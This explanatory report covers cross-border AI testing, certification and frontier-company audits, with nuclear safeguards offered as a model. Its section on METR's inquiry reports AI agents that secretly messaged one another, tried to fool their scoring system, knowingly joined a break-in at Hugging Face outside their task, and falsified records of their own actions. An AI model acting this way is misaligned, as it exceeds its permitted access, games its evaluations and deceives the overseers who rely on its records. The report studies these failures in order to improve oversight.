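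The AI Act allows assessors from outside the EU to act as notified bodies if their country has an agreement that covers this. Most high-risk systems don't require such an agreement because a hiring-software company in Toronto, for example, can assess its own product just as one in Munich can. The Toronto company must appoint a representative in the EU who keeps the documents and answers to the authorities. But the authorities can't enter its office without Canada's help. If they doubt the documents, they may have to rely on information from European customers and on testing the product themselves.

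## Joint tests by national AI institutes

If European authorities tested a Canadian company's hiring software and found it biased, the company might answer that a Canadian laboratory had run the same test and got a better score. Someone would then have to work out whether both had tested the same thing in the same way. A network of government AI institutes has studied this problem since 2024, mostly by testing chatbots and AI agents.

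The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reports that the new name reflects a "re-focus" on methods of testing. The United Kingdom took over as coordinator.

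The network can't inspect developers, punish them or make them hand over a model, and its published documents deal only with shared methods. Some members have powers of their own. The EU's AI Office, for example, can use the AI Act to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. For their joint tests, members have used models that anyone can download or pay to use.

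Members of the network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They plan further guidance, especially on agents.

### One model, three laboratories

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on questions with known answers in the autumn of 2024. On school maths problems, the model first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 6.5 points lower than in the American one. The teams compared code and logs, and found that their software used different methods to extract the model's final answer and set different limits on how much text the model could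 write. After corrections, the model scored 96.2% in Singapore's test, 96.4% in the American one and 94.8% in the British one.

The second gap came from differences in method, not from a mistake. On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 out of 100 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The American testers had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions. If a law set the pass mark at 80, the model would pass only in the United States. The American score is a better guide to how the model performs with careful prompting, and the British score to how it performs when someone simply asks a question.

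### Harmful requests in ten languages

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The full set had 699 prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in all. A third model judged the answers, and then people at each institute did too.

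Human evaluators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and their weakest area was resisting jailbreaks. In the Japanese institute's analysis, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 26.3% of the time in English and 63.7% in Japanese. On privacy, though, the models did worse in English than in the other languages.

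The judge model's ratings differed from the human ratings on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Most often, the answer opened with a warning but still gave the harmful information, and the judge model rated it acceptable because of the warning.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a November 2026 analysis of African projects, calls the exercise "extractive collaboration". Singapore led the exercise and built the tools, while Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote them up. Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures, and the records don't show that it had the right to repeat the test. A country in that position can report that a model does badly in its language but can't easily check whether this is still true after the model changes. Kenya had a larger part in the next exercise, for which it wrote ten of the fraud tasks and their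 tools.

### Agents that leak, cheat and hack

The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered agents. In the part that Singapore led, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as posting tweets from a file in which one tweet included a password. Two judge models and human graders assessed everything the agents did, including their stated reasoning.

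*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete it, so a low pass rate doesn't necessarily mean an agent was unsafe. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The judge models did worse at grading agents than they had at grading chatbots. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

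Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the other part, on hacking. They gave two more models 119 puzzles from two existing benchmarks, with ten attempts at each, and varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process hardly helped. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results but not the other's.

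### The same tasks, built twice

In 2026, Singapore and South Korea tried a stricter comparison without the rest of the network. Their two institutes agreed on 12 routine tasks, three models, the scoring criteria and the judge model, but built their test software separately (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). In one task, an assistant has to arrange a meeting with another firm and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. It must also send a reminder, only to its own firm's staff, that they are considering suing the other firm.

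Each model attempted each task ten times in each country. The table gives the share of runs in which the model did everything correctly and safely.

| Tasks | Model | Singapore's software | Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six designed by Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Six designed by Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

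Five of the six pairs of results differ by no more than five points, but Model B's results on Singapore's tasks differ by 23. Data leaks explain almost none of that gap. Model B handled the data safely in all 60 runs in Singapore and 59 of 60 in Korea, but it did the work fully correctly in only 35 of the runs in Singapore and 21 of those in Korea.

Both laboratories ranked the three models in the same order on each set of tasks. A company choosing between the models could have relied on either country's results, but a regulator with a pass mark of 50% could not, because Model B would have passed Singapore's tasks in one country and failed them in the other.

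### What has to match

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the guidance from Seoul, advises laboratories always to score answers with the same criteria and graders, but gives them more freedom in how they obtain the answers. A laboratory that wants to compare how two models respond to the same request should give both the same prompt. One that wants to measure the most each model can do should look for the best prompt for each, using practice questions that don't count towards the final score.

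Institutes running a joint test should record the prompts, the temperature, the model's version and whether its safeguards were on. They should also record which company hosted the model, since some hosts run compressed copies that perform worse. Nobody can tell in advance which of these details will matter. Instructions helped move the reading scores by almost ten points in 2024 but made no clear difference to the hacking scores in 2025.

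The number of attempts matters too. On 45 of the 79 puzzles in the easier hacking benchmark, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. If an agent solves a puzzle three times in ten, one laboratory could report a 30% success rate and another could count the puzzle as solved. Counting it as solved makes sense for hacking, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, but the average is more useful for a benefits agent.

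Translation can change what a prompt tests. Vij and colleagues report that a request to "forge" handwriting became, in Malay, a request to copy it, which sounds innocent. Another prompt asked for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test respect for copyright, but the copyright had expired in Canada, where the Cantonese graders worked. In tests of agents, translators also have to deal with computer code. If they translate a name in the task but not in the tool that looks it up, the agent fails for a reason unrelated to safety.

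Even with a perfect translation, graders can disagree. When a model explained how someone might disable copyright protection, the French grader thought it had given usable instructions and the English grader did not, although the two answers were similar. Korean reviewers disagreed among themselves, and one sometimes changed their mind on a second reading.

The guidance covers only existing automated tests, mainly tests of ability. It leaves out agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Two laboratories could therefore follow it exactly and report the same score without a shared rule for deciding whether the model passed.

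### When 93% agreement is weak

Suppose a French and a Korean grader each read 200 chatbot answers and decide which are degrading.

| | Korean grader: degrading | Korean grader: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| French grader: degrading | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| French grader: acceptable | 8 | 182 | 190 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

They agree on 186 of the 200 answers, or 93%. But both graders find nearly everything acceptable, so they would agree most of the time even if they picked the degrading answers at random. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic in 1960, now called Cohen's kappa, that corrects for this:

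κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The French grader calls 5% of answers degrading and the Korean grader 6%. By chance, both would call an answer degrading 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3% of the time, and both would call it acceptable 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 89.6%, and kappa is (0.93 − 0.896) ÷ (1 − 0.896), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Of the 18 answers that at least one grader called degrading, both called only four degrading.

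If each grader had called half the answers degrading, the same 93% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.86. Kappa therefore depends on both the graders and how common degrading answers are in the sample, so a laboratory should publish the whole table with it.

The Japanese institute published such tables for 400 answers from each of the two models in the multilingual exercise. For one model, the judge model and the human graders agreed on 90% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.62. For the other, they agreed on 95%, but kappa was only 0.52 because the judge model flagged just 11 of the 30 answers that people found unacceptable. These figures may overstate agreement, since the human graders could see the judge model's verdicts. In the next exercise, the institutes kept those verdicts separate from the grading sheets.

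### AI Verify and a table of equivalents

Singapore has also tried to make companies' own checks understandable abroad. In 2022 its government launched AI Verify, a testing framework and free software built around 11 principles, including fairness, safety and human oversight. A company answers questions about its procedures and points to evidence, such as a record of who approved a system. The software also runs technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability, mainly on models that classify or predict. Chatbots have a separate toolkit, Moonshot, which Singapore used for the network's multilingual tests. AI Verify produces a report but sets no pass mark, and the company can do all the work itself.

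In 2023 Singapore and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a crosswalk, a table that matches AI Verify's checks to the parts of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. That framework is voluntary advice on how to govern, map, measure and manage risks. A company that has documented its system for AI Verify can use the crosswalk to see which parts of NIST's advice it has already followed.

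This saves paperwork but is not mutual recognition. Neither government promised to accept the other's results, and NIST issues no certificate for Singapore to accept. The crosswalk compares the provisions of the two documents, not how strictly anyone applies them.

### How a certificate crosses a border

Certificates are more widely accepted across borders than reports. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct faults. An outside certifier examines the documents, interviews staff and looks for evidence that they follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a check every year.

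The value of an AI management system certificate depends on the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for firms that issue these certificates, including what their auditors must know about AI. A national accreditation body checks the certifier. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic announced a certificate from Schellman, an American firm accredited by the American body ANAB.

Accreditation bodies also check one another under an agreement set up by the International Accreditation Forum. Teams from several countries periodically examine each national body, and the bodies that pass treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. A buyer in Tokyo can then have some confidence in an American certifier without investigating it. The agreement doesn't oblige governments to accept that certifier's certificates for legal purposes. The European Commission, for example, rejected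 ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for presuming conformity with the AI Act.

### What the certificate leaves out

ISO/IEC 42001, like the European standard EN 18286, lets an auditor check whether a company sets limits for its models, but not whether those limits are right. Two companies that sell chatbots to welfare offices could both be certified even if one refuses to release a model that demeans more than one claimant in 1,000 and the other accepts one in 50. PIP, the maker of the fraudulent breast implants, also had a certified quality system.

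A certificate may cover only some of a company's products or offices, so a buyer has to read its scope. The company may also release several new models between yearly visits. The certificate is still of some use after something goes wrong, because investigators should be able to find out who approved the model and what the tests showed.

An authority that wants to know how a model behaves needs test results. Laboratories that test products such as food or steel can seek accreditation to another standard, ISO/IEC 17025, for particular methods. Under a separate agreement, accreditation bodies in the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation recognise one another's accredited laboratories, which helps test reports from one country gain acceptance in another. To stay accredited, laboratories must compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can.

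Singapore and South Korea's joint test of 12 tasks is an early version of such a comparison for AI. Before a test like this could support a certificate, the two institutes would have to explain why Model B scored 58% in one country and 35% in the other.

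## Outside audits of frontier AI companies

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released. The national institutes' joint tests used public models, so they could not have covered it. Outsiders can assess such a model, or the company that trained it, only if they can see what the company keeps private.

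*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors check developers' claims about safety and security, and examine the whole company instead of one model at a time. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have some stake in the demand for audits. But the paper also lists in detail what each kind of audit would miss.

### What an auditor can examine

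| Evidence | What it can help to show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to test questions | Whether a dangerous ability appears in ordinary testing | Abilities that the testers failed to bring out |
| The same model without its safety filters | How much harm it could do if the filters failed | How often the filters fail |
| The weights and the model's internal activity | Whether the model is hiding an ability | Much of what goes on inside, which researchers can't yet interpret |
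| Training logs and records of computing power | Whether the company trained a model it did not declare | Whether somebody falsified the records |
| Staff interviews and records of decisions | Whether people follow the company's written rules | Anything staff don't know or won't say |

An auditor who examines only one part of a company can reach the wrong conclusion about the whole. Suppose a developer guards its chatbot well but keeps the model's weights on a poorly protected server. An auditor who tests only the chatbot will write a favorable report, even though a thief could copy the weights and run the model without any safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

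Records of computing power are useful because training a large model takes so much of it. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and an auditor checks a period of 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. Declared projects account for 8.1 million of these, and maintenance and idle time for another 500,000, which leaves 400,000 (4.4%) unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the unexplained chip-days add up to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵, so the company could have trained such a model in that time without declaring it. This accounting is technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors will often have to take the company's word for it.

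### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how far an outsider can rely on the result.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; test access to versions of one system, some documents | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undeclared models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
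| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of training records, staff interviews | The auditor repeated the company's tests with the same results, and the company followed its own release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, weights and records | The company carried out no undeclared training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring system; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |
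| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; everything above, plus data centres and hardware | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors at the two lowest levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can find mistakes and carelessness, but they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, much as TÜV Rheinland did with the breast-implant maker PIP. AAL-1 auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, while AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, for example by comparing what staff describe with what the written rules require.

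At AAL-4, auditors are as suspicious as arms treaty inspectors and assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. Several teams work independently, visit data centres at short notice, offer rewards to whistleblowers and take apart sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" and suggest that the United States and China may need it to verify any cooperation on AI safety. A rival government would have good reason to reject anything less, because AAL-3 works only if the monitoring equipment is sound and at least one of the auditors is honest.

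In January 2026 only AAL-1 was feasible. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year and that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Audit fees are small next to what these companies spend on computing, so confidentiality is probably a bigger obstacle than cost.

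### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, had recently argued that independent researchers should investigate the most serious cases of misbehaviour by AI agents, or at least review the company's own investigation. It wanted them to find out what motivated the misbehaviour and how training had produced those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI then asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to analyse its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

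OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a series of hacking exercises. The exercises' designers estimated that 30% to 40% of them were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to fool the scoring system. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which also sets out the terms of the inquiry.

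Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. They received the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had shut down, and they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each set of records.

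METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. The impossible exercises contributed by pushing agents to search widely for ways to cheat. Agents also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, and METR found small falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts.

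This was an investigation rather than an audit, because METR had seven questions to answer but no criteria that OpenAI could pass or fail. It also doesn't clearly match any one AAL. Six days is short even for AAL-1, but reading internal records and interviewing staff, as METR did, are more typical of AAL-2.

### What METR could not settle

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records METR read dated from 7 July or later. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. METR could not investigate either of these activities.

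The agreed terms also excluded whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR had made that last question central to its earlier proposal. OpenAI also cut from the published report some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

METR had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that models process). This was too much for people to read, so METR gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. METR found that its analysis agents made errors and often sided with the agents they were reading about. One described an act without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. METR didn't notice any lies, but was not confident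 that it would have noticed them.

A model from a rival company could have checked some of this work, though OpenAI would have had to let that company's software read its internal records.

Some records were also missing. METR picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it, and estimated that it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about six points. The missing activity is unlikely to change the account of what hundreds of agents did together. It matters more for determining whether any agent managed to erase the records of its own actions, since a single case would show that one had. METR found no such case but could not rule it out.

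### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Even an unpaid auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company can refuse it access next time. METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though METR stated that OpenAI had made no important cuts beyond those marked in the text.

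Most auditors charge for their work, and a company that chooses its own auditor can replace a strict one. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, avoid depending on any one client, and wait before taking jobs with companies they have audited. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one the US Congress created for accounting firms in 2002 after the Enron scandal. At AAL-3, somebody other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

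An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such changes make a large difference. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories. These auditors earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

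A central fund would be easy to copy for AI. Random assignment would achieve less at first because so few organisations are qualified to do the audits. Repeating an audit of a whole company also costs far more than repeating a measurement at a chimney.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. Six leading American developers have instead agreed to hire their own auditors by then.

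### Models that change after the audit

To stop companies from relying on outdated audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate name the model version and safety settings it covers, and lapse or drop to a lower grade when these change significantly. Auditors would review a company's safety culture once or twice a year, examine major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the live service continuously.

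Nobody has agreed how much an AI system must change before its audit certificate is cancelled. If a developer updates its chatbot every week and every update cancels the certificate, the certificate will hardly ever be valid. If only a new model cancels it, the developer can change the old one substantially without a review. A compromise would be to reopen the audit only if an update changed the results of a repeated test by more than an agreed margin.

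Models can also sometimes recognise a test, much as Volkswagen's engine software did, so auditors need evidence from ordinary use as well.

### Proving that customers get the tested model

A company might have one model audited and then serve its customers another, by mistake or because the other is cheaper to run. At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical patterns in the two models' answers. This should expose a crude swap but could miss a small alteration. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs could provide stronger evidence that the models match, without revealing the weights.

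A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. An audit could use it as follows:

1. The developer loads the model into the enclave and the auditor loads the test questions. Neither can see what the other has loaded.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the weights and the software, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
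3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share, along with the signed hash.
4. The servers that later run the model for customers produce signed hashes of their own. If these match the first one, the servers are running the tested model.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried out enclaves on Nvidia chips with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues report that these trials involved only small systems not in commercial use.

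Enclaves also require everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer and the secrecy of its keys. In October 2025 researchers in the United States showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract such keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. A developer that runs its own data centres has that access. An enclave may therefore stop an auditor from copying the weights but fail to convince a rival government that the developer is honest.

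A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. When the model answers a question, the developer's computer also produces a proof that the committed weights produce that answer. The auditor can check the proof quickly and learns nothing else about the weights. The auditor would ask for proofs during the test, and later for proofs of a random sample of the answers given to customers.

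Tobin South and colleagues showed in 2024 how to attach zero-knowledge proofs to benchmark results. That year, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang produced a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That is far too slow to do for every answer, and frontier models are much larger.

Spot checks might be enough, though. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, the chance that 100 random checks would all miss it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it did so for only 1% of answers, the chance would rise to 37%. At 15 minutes per proof, the 100 checks would take one machine 25 hours. For the checks to work, the company would have to record its answers before it learned which ones the auditor had picked.

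Neither technique can show that the company isn't running another model somewhere the auditor doesn't know about. The auditor would need the records of computing power to find such a model.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives developers one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

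Under the safety chapter, independent outside evaluators must test a model before release unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer must justify either exception in its report to the EU's AI Office. The evaluators have to examine only the model, not the rest of the company, so this requirement is closest to AAL-1.

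The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the source code. Unlike METR, it doesn't need a company's invitation. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. As with the standards for high-risk systems, a company that doesn't use the code of practice has to show that it complies in another way.

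### The Joint Commitment and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a promise to the US president. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checking. Companies should have controls that monitor their models during training and use, including controls to stop models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that these controls work. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

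On 3 December, the companies and the White House's AI task force agreed on deadlines, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company is to set up its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for minimum oversight standards.

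The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. If the auditors help write those standards, they will later judge companies against their own work. The reported terms don't specify how much an auditor must be able to see, so either a three-week review at AAL-1 or a year's work at AAL-2 would apparently satisfy them.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is even vaguer. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral but not Google or Meta. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), they promised ways to shut their systems down, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". A company could decide that testing was not appropriate for any of its models and still claim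 to have kept its promise. The EU's code also allows exceptions, but it lists them and requires companies to justify using one.

### What happens to a company that fails

| | EU code and AI Act | US Joint Commitment | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Tests of the model, with listed exceptions | An auditor assesses the company's controls | Testing "where appropriate" |
| Date | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Auditor by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | None |
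| Who decides that a company has failed | The European Commission | No outside authority | No outside authority |
| Consequence | Fine, restriction or withdrawal of the model | Bad publicity | Bad publicity |

The largest possible EU fine is the same as for high-risk systems. A company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, and losing the right to offer a model in the EU's 27 countries could cost it even more.

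President Trump called the American commitment "morally binding", and Faisal reports that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might still face legal trouble for deceiving its customers or investors. The Federal Trade Commission normally handles deception of consumers, but Duball notes that Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. The French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc.

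Private lawsuits may put more pressure on American companies than either pledge. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. If it goes ahead, the plaintiffs could seek a court order for OpenAI's internal documents, including some on subjects METR had agreed not to investigate.

The EU's AI Act also has a gap, because it mostly applies to models that companies put on the market. About 95% of the agents in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI said it had not intended for release. The American Joint Commitment would apply to a model like that because it covers training as well as use, but OpenAI would face no penalty for breaking the commitment.

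## Nuclear and chemical weapons inspection as a model

The European Commission can investigate AI companies, but it can't inspect a government's own AI projects. Arms inspectors have checked governments for decades, on terms that those governments agreed to and sometimes went back on.

UN officials want independent checks on AI too. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods of verifying those risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he named nuclear energy, aviation and medicine as technologies that earned trust because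 their makers were accountable for them. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for "red lines" and independent verification of AI safety, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’ as nations compete* (2026).

### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to make any and let the IAEA verify this. The IAEA's 2022 glossary describes the checks, which it calls safeguards:

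1. Declaration. The country lists its nuclear material and describes every facility that handles it. It then reports any change in the stock within 30 days of the end of the month.
2. Accounting. Each facility takes stock and compares the count with its books. If a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg, it should have 320 kg left. If it finds only 319 kg, the other kilogram is "material unaccounted for".
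3. Seals and cameras. These cover the time between visits. A seal doesn't keep anyone out, but it shows whether somebody has opened a container. If it is broken, inspectors measure the contents again.
4. Inspection. Inspectors examine the records, count items and measure some of them. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, but can make some visits without notice.

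Accounting for nuclear material works less well at large plants. Some material sticks in the pipes, and no measurement is exact. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1% comes to 80 kg, enough for several bombs. Seals and cameras help because they don't depend on measuring the material.

### What Iraq hid

Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted safeguards, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site that the IAEA visited regularly. The routine inspections could show that Iraq's declaration was correct, but not that it was complete.

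The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it must declare more, including their uranium mines, and open more places to inspectors. The IAEA can ask to visit an undeclared location to resolve a question, usually at 24 hours' notice. For a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting, the notice can be two hours. Inspectors may also wipe surfaces with a cloth and analyse the dust, since microscopic particles can reveal what people handled there. A country can protect commercial or military secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment, but inspectors must still be able to answer the question they came to resolve.

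The Additional Protocol is voluntary. In 2024, 137 countries had both the protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. This weaker conclusion does not imply that a country is hiding material, but Iraq could have received one like it in the 1980s.

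### How "peaceful use" became 8 kilograms

The IAEA turned the principle of peaceful use into something inspectors could measure. Its criterion is that no country diverts nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons "or for purposes unknown". A country that can't explain where its plutonium went therefore fails, even if inspectors can't prove that it is building a bomb.

The threshold is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. Inspectors also need to find out in time, so the IAEA estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) gives the timeliness goals in the last column, which apply unless the agency has concluded that a country has no undeclared material.

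| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

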